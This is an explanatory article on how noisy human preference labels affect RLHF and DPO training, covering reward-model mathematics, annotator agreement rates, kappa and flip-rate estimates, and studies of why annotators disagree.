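# How preference-label noise affects language model alignment training

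## How preference labels train a language model

Developers tune large language models on preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator judged better. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading models. Annotators are sometimes careless and often disagree, so some labels name the worse answer. These errors are commonly called preference-label noise.

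In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date, a trip to the beach. Summary A mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and includes his questions about what to bring and what to do. Summary B, from another model, leaves out the meeting but mentions the bicycle ride, his nerves and the fact that this is his first ever date. If an annotator picks B, the label records only "B over A, for this post", without the reason or how strongly the annotator preferred B. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, since both answers in a pair can be bad.

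A second annotator might well have picked A. Suppose, then, that a quarter of the labels in a dataset are wrong. A quarter is a plausible starting figure, though how often annotators agree has to be measured, and agreement is not the same as accuracy. Developers still get better models from such data. Why does the training work, and does its success show that developers can do without an exact objective, meaning a training target whose optimum is precisely what they want? Both answers depend on where the labels enter the training and how they affect it mathematically.

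### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, annotators write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the developers train the pretrained model to imitate them. The resulting model is the first policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever produces the behaviour (here, the answers). Developers also keep a frozen copy, called the reference policy, for later use.

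Next, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and an annotator ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 labels, one per pair, so four answers give six labels and nine give 36. This saves a great deal of labour, but one mistake can affect several labels. An annotator who ranks the best of nine answers last reverses eight labels.

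The labels then train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. No annotator ever supplies such a number, so the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

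The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for the prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 in favor of y₁ gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted rewards in this way to comparisons of short video clips and likened the method to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

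The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to the scores of both summaries changes nothing, so a score cannot show whether an answer is good in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero. At a gap of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time, even if no one makes a mistake. People may not actually choose this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a more complex process and does not claim that human values are a single number.

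Write y⁺ for the answer that the label names as better and y⁻ for the other one. The reward-model loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and training adjusts the network to make the average of this quantity over the whole dataset as small as possible. If B scores 1 point more than A and the label says B, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If the label says A while the scores stay put, the loss is −log 0.269, or 1.313. A table in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which documents a public set of human comparisons, lists the same two values.

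### Training the policy under a KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developers train the policy to write answers that score well, subject to a penalty for straying from the reference policy. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) the same probability under the reference policy. The policy should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over those answers. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of departure.

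Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores may be worthless on very different text, and training a policy to maximise them can lead to over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

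To illustrate the trade-off, suppose there are only two possible summaries, A with a score of 0 and B with a score of 1. The reference policy produces each half the time, and β is 1.

| How often the policy writes B | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the reference policy) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The best policy writes B 73% of the time. The general solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took over from earlier work, is

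π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π* is the best policy and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1 and an even start, the policy writes B exactly as often as Bradley-Terry annotators would choose it. With β at 0.1 the odds in favour of B become e¹⁰ to 1, about 22,000 to 1. A weak penalty thus converts a modest lean among annotators into something close to a fixed habit, and then it matters much more which answer has the higher score than how much higher the score is. This bears on noise, because errors that shrink the gap between two scores without reversing it may leave such a policy almost unchanged.

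A real language model has too many possible answers to list, and because text comes in discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), the objective has no simple gradient. The usual tool is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the rest, in steps small enough to keep training stable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The annotators' judgements affect the policy only through the reward model, which is now scoring answers that no annotator has seen. A wrong label therefore does harm to the extent that the reward model learns from it. Casper and colleagues stress that the reward model may also generalise badly even when all the labels are correct.

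### How DPO merges the last two steps

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model and with PPO. Their starting point is the formula for the best policy, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Read this way, a policy's probabilities already imply a reward for every answer. The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over all possible answers that no one can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

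−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. For the toy policy that writes B 73% of the time, with β still at 1 and a label of B, the logarithms are 0.380 for B and −0.620 for A. Their difference is an implied reward gap of 1, and the loss is 0.313, the same as for a reward model with that gap.

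With β at 0.1, the policy must shift the odds between the two summaries by a factor of 22,000 to reach the same gap. This requires only a modest change to each token's probability, because the probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each summary has about thirty tokens, the policy can reach the gap by raising the probability of each token in B by about 18% and lowering that of each token in A by about 15%.

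DPO and PPO aim at the same optimum when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, but they use preference labels differently. DPO uses each label to directly adjust the probabilities of the two answers the annotator compared. With PPO, each label is one of many that together shape a reward model, whose scores then guide the policy's training on newly generated text. Label noise could therefore affect the two methods differently, and only experiments can show by how much.

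### What it means for a label to be wrong

The annotator who chose B over A may have clicked the wrong button or skimmed the post. Such mistakes can happen even when one answer is much better than the other. Casper and colleagues attribute them to boredom, time pressure and payment per example. The plain Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for them, because it assumes that the chance of choosing the worse answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between the answers grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the annotator responds at random 10% of the time, which leaves a 5% chance of a wrong choice even when one clip is far better.

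The two summaries may also be about equally good, so that chance decides the label. How such near-ties are recorded depends largely on the interface. Christiano and colleagues let annotators declare a tie, recorded it as half a vote for each clip, and discarded pairs that an annotator could not compare. Lambert describes rating scales with an even number of steps, which rule out ties, and notes that developers commonly reduce even graded ratings to a choice of one response before training. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add a related case from survey research, the non-attitude, in which the annotator has no preference and answers only because they have to.

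Slips are the clearest example of random flips, which are wrong labels that occur regardless of the content of the answers. Errors on near-ties fit this definition less well because they occur where the answers are close in quality, but the labeler's guess still favours neither answer.

Systematic errors push labels in a consistent direction. If annotators tend to mistake length for thoroughness, their labels will wrongly favour the longer response in thousands of pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives length and unwarranted confidence as examples of what can sway a labeller, and Lambert adds flattery. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across annotators, in which case hiring more of them will not average the error away.

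Finally, two annotators may both read the post carefully and still want different things from a summary. One may want it to mention the poster's nervousness, while the other wants only the facts that bear on the advice. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Such annotators differ in their values, or at least their criteria. It is hard to say that either is wrong, but training on a single reward model still treats the minority's labels as noise.

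Calling a label wrong requires a standard, and researchers have used several. Stiennon and colleagues took their own judgement as the truth and trained their annotators to match it. Others count a label as wrong if it differs from the majority label, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as the usual training target. Expert judgement can also be the standard, which makes most sense when answers have factual or technical content that lay annotators may miss. The researchers, annotators and experts who set these standards may not include the user who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to human values in any broader sense.

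Experimenters who want full control over the labels replace people with a gold reward model, whose scores they treat as correct by definition. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter scorer in the same way and breaks exact ties at random. Because the true label is known for every pair, the experimenter can reverse any chosen share of them. However, "better" then means "better according to this scorer", and the InstructGPT scorer had itself learned from fallible human labels.

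The error rate also depends on the standard used to judge the labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) defines the flip rate ε as the probability that the dataset reverses a true preference, with ε below one half. But the true preference is drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, so at a reward gap of 1 it favours the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time. With a flip rate of 10%, the lower-scoring answer is preferred in 32% of the labels. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, which compares labels with a gold scorer, all 32% are errors.

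## Measuring how often annotators agree

Developers have no gold scorer to check human labels against, but they can have two people judge the same pairs of answers and measure the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs on which both pick the same answer. Two people who guess at random agree on half of all pairs, so a fairly typical rate of 73% is only 23 percentage points above chance.

Labelling a pair a second time costs as much as labelling a new one, and developers tend to prefer labelling new pairs. Stiennon and colleagues sent most pairs of summaries to a single annotator. To compare annotators, they drew 10–20% of each person's questions from a shared pool and labelled some of the pairs themselves.

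### Who agreed with whom

Projects chose their annotators in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues hired through a freelancing platform and two labelling firms, gave everyone paid training, and kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful answers. They also hired a second, "held-out" team from the same suppliers, which took no screening test and produced no training data.

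*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser approach at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers reviewed the twenty or so most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who write well also judge well. The researchers left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers' intuition and measured agreement only afterwards.

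| Source | Judges compared | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | Summaries from one 1.3-billion-parameter model | 77% ± 2 |
| | Researchers with each other | The same | 73% ± 4 |
| | Annotators with researchers | Training data | 73% ± 3 |
| | Annotators with each other | Training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened annotators with each other | Answers to a wide range of prompts | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
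| | Held-out annotators with each other | The same kind of task | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 320 pairs of replies in conversations | About 63% |

The first two rows suggest that trained annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Agreement between annotators and researchers was four points higher, but the error bars are one standard error each, so the gap could easily be chance.

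Agreement also depends on which summaries are compared, and an average hides this variation. When both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy, sampled with a lot of randomness, the least proficient annotators agreed with the researchers only about 65% of the time. When one summary came from a supervised model and the other was the human-written reference, the best annotators agreed with them about 85% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the first kind of comparison and about 80% on the second. Their agreement rose to about 95% in cases they had discussed. The discussion may have corrected misreadings of the post or led one person to give way, and the 95% figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

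In one hard case, annotators compared two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be who dreads shopping for a dress because her mother left when she was 14. Summary A says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says in the post. Summary B mentions only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four annotators chose A and three chose B, and it isn't clear that more careful reading would have settled the disagreement.

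A high agreement rate doesn't show that annotators are judging well, because they can consistently make the same mistakes. In the InstructGPT figures, the team that took no screening test agreed more often than the team that passed one, and the gap is larger than the error bars. The screened annotators may have noticed more things that could count for or against an answer, or the unscreened annotators may have relied on the same simple cues.

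Anthropic's 63% is the lowest rate in the table, even though the dataset already excluded every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor but suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. With only 320 pairs, the standard error is nearly three points. Some of the gap with OpenAI's rate is presumably because Stiennon and colleagues had trained their annotators to agree with them and Bai and colleagues had not.

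### What ties do to the figure

Agreement rates also depend on how a study treats pairs that an annotator considers equal. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had two groups compare 209 pairs of answers from the model Baichuan2-13B, on subjects from general knowledge to mathematics. The experts were well-educated staff with several rounds of annotation training, and the external group came from the general public. Both groups could rate the first answer as better than, worse than or the same as the second.

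The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. For "better" and "worse" verdicts alone, Yan and colleagues report 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite verdicts. These do not add up to 100%, so the count must still include pairs that one group called a tie. Excluding those pairs, the groups agree about 92% of the time (77/83.5).

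So the same 209 pairs can yield an agreement rate of 70%, 77% or 92%. The 92% figure most closely matches the method of Stiennon and colleagues, who excluded a comparison if either judge was indifferent. But many of the Baichuan annotators' questions had a right answer, and an easy "same" button let them skip close calls, so the 92% rate does not mean they were better than OpenAI's annotators.

Yan and colleagues also find that AI annotators built on GPT-4 agree with the experts 64% of the time, and they compare this with the 70% for human annotators. The comparison is unfair to the AI, since the 64% comes from 85 pairs that the team picked mainly because the two human groups disagreed about them.

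### Correcting for chance with kappa

OpenAI's earlier work on the same method reported much lower agreement rates, though on a task with more options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) asked annotators to pick the best of four summaries or four continuations of a story. For the continuations, "best" meant the most positive and happy. When two of the paper's authors did the task themselves, they chose the same text about 60% of the time. Random guessing among four options would produce 25% agreement, compared with 50% for two options.

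Cohen's kappa puts such figures on a common scale. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge picks each option, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 0 when two judges agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The last row of the table is an invented example.

| Judges | Options | Agreement (A) | Chance (C) | Kappa |
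|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 2 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Authors in Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 4 | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Annotators in Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 4 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Annotators in Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | 4 | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Two judges who both prefer the stronger model's answer 80% of the time | 2 | 73% | 68% | 0.16 |

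On this scale, the researchers agreed about as well in 2019 as in 2020. The hired annotators' agreement rose from a kappa below 0.3 to about 0.44 (the 72% in the first table). Between those years, OpenAI replaced a fast online process run by a labelling firm with large batches and close contact with the annotators.

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) report their agreement figures inconsistently. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between the authors and the annotators. The appendix gives the same two numbers as the agreement of annotators with each other, and puts the authors' agreement with annotators at 44% for continuations and 38% for summaries. The table above follows the appendix, which describes the measurement (100 queries, each answered by five annotators and two authors) and gives error bars. Under either reading, kappa for the hired annotators is between 0.17 and 0.28.

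When one model is much stronger than the other, two judges might each favour it 80% of the time. They would then agree on 68% of the pairs even if their choices were statistically independent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so an agreement rate of 73% would be only five percentage points above chance. Agreement rates are therefore hard to compare between datasets that pair strong answers with weak ones and datasets that pair answers from a single model.

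More recent figures use a weighted kappa. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual annotations behind two public datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators judged each pair and could express a strong preference, a slight preference or a tie. HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators per pair rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two answers' ratings serves as the preference.

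Zhang and colleagues report a quadratic version of kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-step scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, a strong and a slight preference for A are one step apart and count 1, while strong preferences for opposite answers are four steps apart and count 16. The formula compares the total with the total expected by chance. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both values are low, but because of the weighting they cannot be compared directly with the 0.46 above or converted into a percentage of matching choices. The HelpSteer2 figure would be higher for the original public release, which left out the pairs with the most disagreement that Zhang and colleagues restored.

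Pairs on which annotators preferred different answers make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. This count leaves out pairs where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. The share of such pairs differs from one minus the agreement rate because each extra annotator adds another chance of disagreement. If each annotator independently makes a mistake on 16% of pairs, two annotators will disagree on 27% of pairs, and a group of four will have at least one disagreement on 50%.

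### From agreement to a flip rate

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, each may be wrong on only about 16%, not 27%, because when they disagree about which of two answers is better, only one of them is wrong. Suppose their errors are independent. Out of 100 pairs, both are right on about 71 and both are wrong on two or three, so they agree on about 73. They disagree on the other 27, and each is wrong on about half of those.

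In general, let ε₁ and ε₂ be the two judges' flip rates. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂)

The left side is kappa when both options are equally common. The right side is a product because each judge's errors reduce agreement by a separate factor. The equation has two unknowns, the judges' flip rates, so calculating one judge's flip rate from the agreement rate requires an assumption about the other judge.

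If two annotators are equally accurate, each one's flip rate is ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2, where A is the rate at which they agree. InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a flip rate of about 16%, and the held-out team agreed 77.3% of the time, which gives 13%. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. That gives a flip rate of about 24.5% if both groups err equally often, but if the researchers never err, the crowdworkers' flip rate is 37%. The crowdworkers' actual rate is probably between these two figures, since OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which suggests that researchers err too. If Anthropic's researchers were wrong on 16% of pairs, the crowdworkers were wrong on about 31%.

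With two agreement rates, the equation can estimate a separate flip rate for each group. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time and with researchers 73% of the time, which implies flip rates of 17% for annotators and 15% for researchers. On the smaller set of summaries from one model, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with annotators 77% of the time, which implies flip rates of 16% for researchers and 10% for annotators. It would be odd for annotators trained to copy the researchers to have a lower flip rate than the researchers themselves. But if the researchers' true agreement with each other was 77%, one standard error higher, both groups' flip rates would be 13%. Flip rates estimated from samples of this size are accurate to within a few percentage points at best.

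Stiennon and colleagues also ran a test that gives evidence about the error rate without using the formula. Some annotators edited existing summaries to improve them, and others chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. The second group preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time. If every edit was a real improvement, they were wrong on 14.4% of the pairs, close to the 17% from the formula. But some edits may have made a summary worse, and these pairs may be easier or harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the match is only weak evidence for the 17% estimate.

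### A test with majority votes

One of the formula's predictions can also be tested on data from the same project. For part of the training data, Stiennon and colleagues had labels from at least three annotators for each pair, so they could compare the majority choice with a researcher's. Single annotators matched the researchers 72% of the time on this part.

Assume again that annotators and researchers are equally good, so that each has a flip rate of 16.8%. A majority of three is wrong if two or all three of its members are wrong, which happens with probability

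3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 7.5%

The vote cuts the error rate by more than half. Its agreement with a researcher rises much less, because the researcher is still wrong on 16.8% of the pairs:

0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168 = 0.78

The formula predicts 78%, and Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%. Under this model, two extra labels per pair triple the labelling cost and raise accuracy by about nine points, from 83% to 92.5%. The observed figures rise by only five points because the researcher's own mistakes hide the rest of the gain.

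The 72% agreement between two judges could also arise if 44% of pairs were so clear that nobody got them wrong and judges chose at random on the other 56%. Voting would then leave agreement at 72%, because the majority of three random choices is also random. The observed 77% is much closer to the first account's prediction, which it matches within one point. However, Stiennon and colleagues give no error bar for the 77%, and their other agreement rates have errors of two to four points. The result is evidence against completely random choices on the unclear pairs, but it cannot rule out milder versions of this explanation.

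### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally difficult, but the range from 65% to 85% shows that difficulty varies, which makes the true flip rate higher than the estimate. In the coin-toss example, the average flip rate is 28%, or one minus the agreement rate, but the formula still gives 17%. If judges are equally good, err independently on each pair and never do worse than chance, the true flip rate must lie between 17% and 28%.

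A milder mixture fits the majority-vote data slightly better than assuming all pairs are equally difficult. If about a fifth of the pairs are coin tosses and annotators err on 13% of the others, two annotators agree 72% of the time and the majority of three matches a researcher 77% of the time, both as observed. The average flip rate is then 20%. These numbers are only an illustration, because one percentage point of sampling error would change them noticeably. Still, a flip rate of 17% to 20% is easier to defend than 28% for OpenAI's summary data.

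The other assumption is that annotators err independently, and the estimate is further off when this one fails. Suppose that 10% of pairs contain a confidently written falsehood that fools every annotator, and that errors on the rest are independent. If overall agreement is 73%, the flip rate is about 27%, while the formula gives 16% because shared mistakes count as agreement. The agreement rate sets only a minimum for the flip rate. Each disagreement contains one error, so the annotators' average flip rate must be at least half the disagreement rate, or 13.5% when agreement is 73%. It sets no maximum, since annotators who all made the same mistakes would agree perfectly.

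A result from InstructGPT suggests that the errors depend partly on what the answers contain. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. If annotators disagreed only because of random slips, a model would have nothing to learn about particular annotators and should predict both equally well. The difference is under three points, but it indicates that some disagreement follows habits or tastes that a reward model can learn.

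Annotators may disagree on some pairs because they want different things from an answer, not because any of them made an error. Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains most of the disagreement in their two datasets. The number the equation gives for such pairs does not measure mistakes.

A flip rate estimated from agreement includes the choices of the lower-reward answer that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, while the ε of Chowdhury and colleagues excludes them. Two attentive annotators who choose as the model describes will agree on only 61% of pairs when the reward gap is 1, and on 73% when it is about 1.65. An agreement of 73% is therefore compatible with an ε of zero and a flip rate of 16% against the higher-reward answer.

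## Finding out why annotators disagree

One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the model to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. The first answer describes, in the server's voice, how robust and scalable it is. The second shows the program's command prompt, followed by "Now what?" Two annotators can read both answers carefully and still disagree, because the user didn't make clear which kind of pretending they wanted. Asking annotators to read more carefully might help when one of them has skimmed the answers, but it would not resolve this disagreement.

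Disagreements have four main causes: careless mistakes, responses that are almost equally good, unclear instructions (in the user's prompt or the labelling guidelines) and differences in what people want. Each should leave a different pattern on closer inspection.

| Cause | Same person, asked again | Stated strength of preference | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The person who slipped usually switches | Weak or strong | That person concedes quickly |
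| Near-tie | Both switch about half the time | Weak | Neither defends the choice |
| Unclear instructions | Both usually repeat their choice | Often strong | They agree once someone settles the instruction |
| Genuine difference | Both usually repeat their choice | Often strong | Both keep their choice |

Only discussion can distinguish between the last two rows. An annotator who always reads "helpful" the same way will give the same label every time, so consistency checks can't detect differences of interpretation, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. Annotators may give way in a discussion without being persuaded, so they should write down their reasons beforehand and relabel in private afterwards.

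Collecting more labels on a single pair gives only limited help in finding out why annotators disagree. If four annotators guess on a near-tie, they split 3–1 half the time and 2–2 only 37.5% of the time. If each errs on 10% of clear pairs, they also split 3–1 on about 29% of those. A lone dissenter may have been careless or faced a close call, and how strongly the annotators say they prefer their choices helps to tell which.

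### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first rated one answer much better, and 59% (17 of 29) when they had rated it slightly better.

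These people were judging answers to their own questions, yet they matched their earlier choices slightly less often than OpenAI's annotators matched each other. The comparison is rough because the material was different and a switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. If every judgement had the same independent chance of error, 68% self-agreement would imply a flip rate of 20%. Near-ties could explain the gap between strong and slight preferences, but the gap's standard error is about 11 points, so part of it may be chance.

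Changing how annotators are asked to judge answers can also change their labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators on a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. Each annotator judged the same pairs twice, once by choosing between the answers and once by rating each answer from 1 to 5. Their choices matched their own ratings on 60% of pairs, counting "no preference" as a third option. Two annotators who both chose between the answers agreed on 59%. Reversals, where two judgments favored opposite answers, were less common within one person (12%) than between two people (19%), which suggests that some differences between people are stable.

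Only about a quarter of the pairs that divided annotators most sharply in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the pair. However, each pair had only two annotators. If a divisive pair splits two people half the time, even two rounds in the same format would flag the same pairs only about half the time.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeat labels also take time and money, and that longer sessions make annotators more careless and more easily distracted. The second label may then be worse than the first.

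### What divides annotators in public datasets

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging only if at least one annotator had more than a slight preference, which excluded many near-ties. By this count, annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

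This filter does not remove accidental labeling errors. To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset with these causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
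| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

In a typical disagreement over length, annotators compared two answers to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude from such cases that most disagreements are not errors, and they estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements.

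That figure probably overstates how often taste is the cause. None of the ten categories covers mistakes by the annotator. "Errors" refers to faults in the answers, which one annotator may have missed. The coders looked for reasons in the pairs, and two answers nearly always differ in length or format. Coding pairs on which everyone agreed would be a useful control. If length differed just as noticeably in 38% of those, length would explain little about the disagreements. The project also used existing labels, so nobody asked the original annotators to judge a pair again.

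Whether a sincere difference of taste counts as an error depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, those who provide evidence, and those who have authority of their own. It places InstructGPT's annotators in the first group. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In that role, an annotator who sincerely prefers short answers is wrong if the researchers prefer long ones, but the same label would be useful information if the annotators were there to show what different users want.

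### What reward models learn from a split

If two annotators choose A and two choose B, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is lowest when both answers have the same score. Reward models do not reliably score such answers equally on new pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One of them, trained to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings, gave the two answers an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong opposing preferences, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. The gap for sharp splits was closer to the gap for clear wins than to the gap for ties. The model probably gave high scores to features that usually win, whether or not annotators agreed about the particular pair.

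The researchers also tried to identify sharply divided pairs by their small score gaps. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The task is difficult partly because a single score per answer can't distinguish a near-tie from an even split between strong preferences, since both call for a gap of zero.

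Models that predicted both the average opinion and its spread did better. The best reached 0.58 to 0.65 while picking the preferred answer about as accurately as before. The improvement is modest, but mistakes that annotators make regardless of content could not be predicted from the text. The result is therefore better evidence than the list of causes that some disagreement depends on what the answers contain.

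### Checking labels with a committee of reward models

Reward models can also recheck labels much more cheaply than people can. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw on an audit of Anthropic's dataset that they had described in a 2024 preprint. Eight reward models that scored well on a public benchmark voted on each pair. None of their votes matched the human label on 7.1% of the pairs, and only a few did on another 18.7%.

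Three annotators then relabelled 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. The team found six sources of unreliability:

- plain mistakes
- subjective questions with too little context
- different criteria
- different thresholds for the same criterion
- pairs in which both answers are harmful
- pairs in which both answers are wrong or irrelevant

In one case, the original annotator plainly made a mistake. A user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the annotator preferred an answer that kept talking about board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

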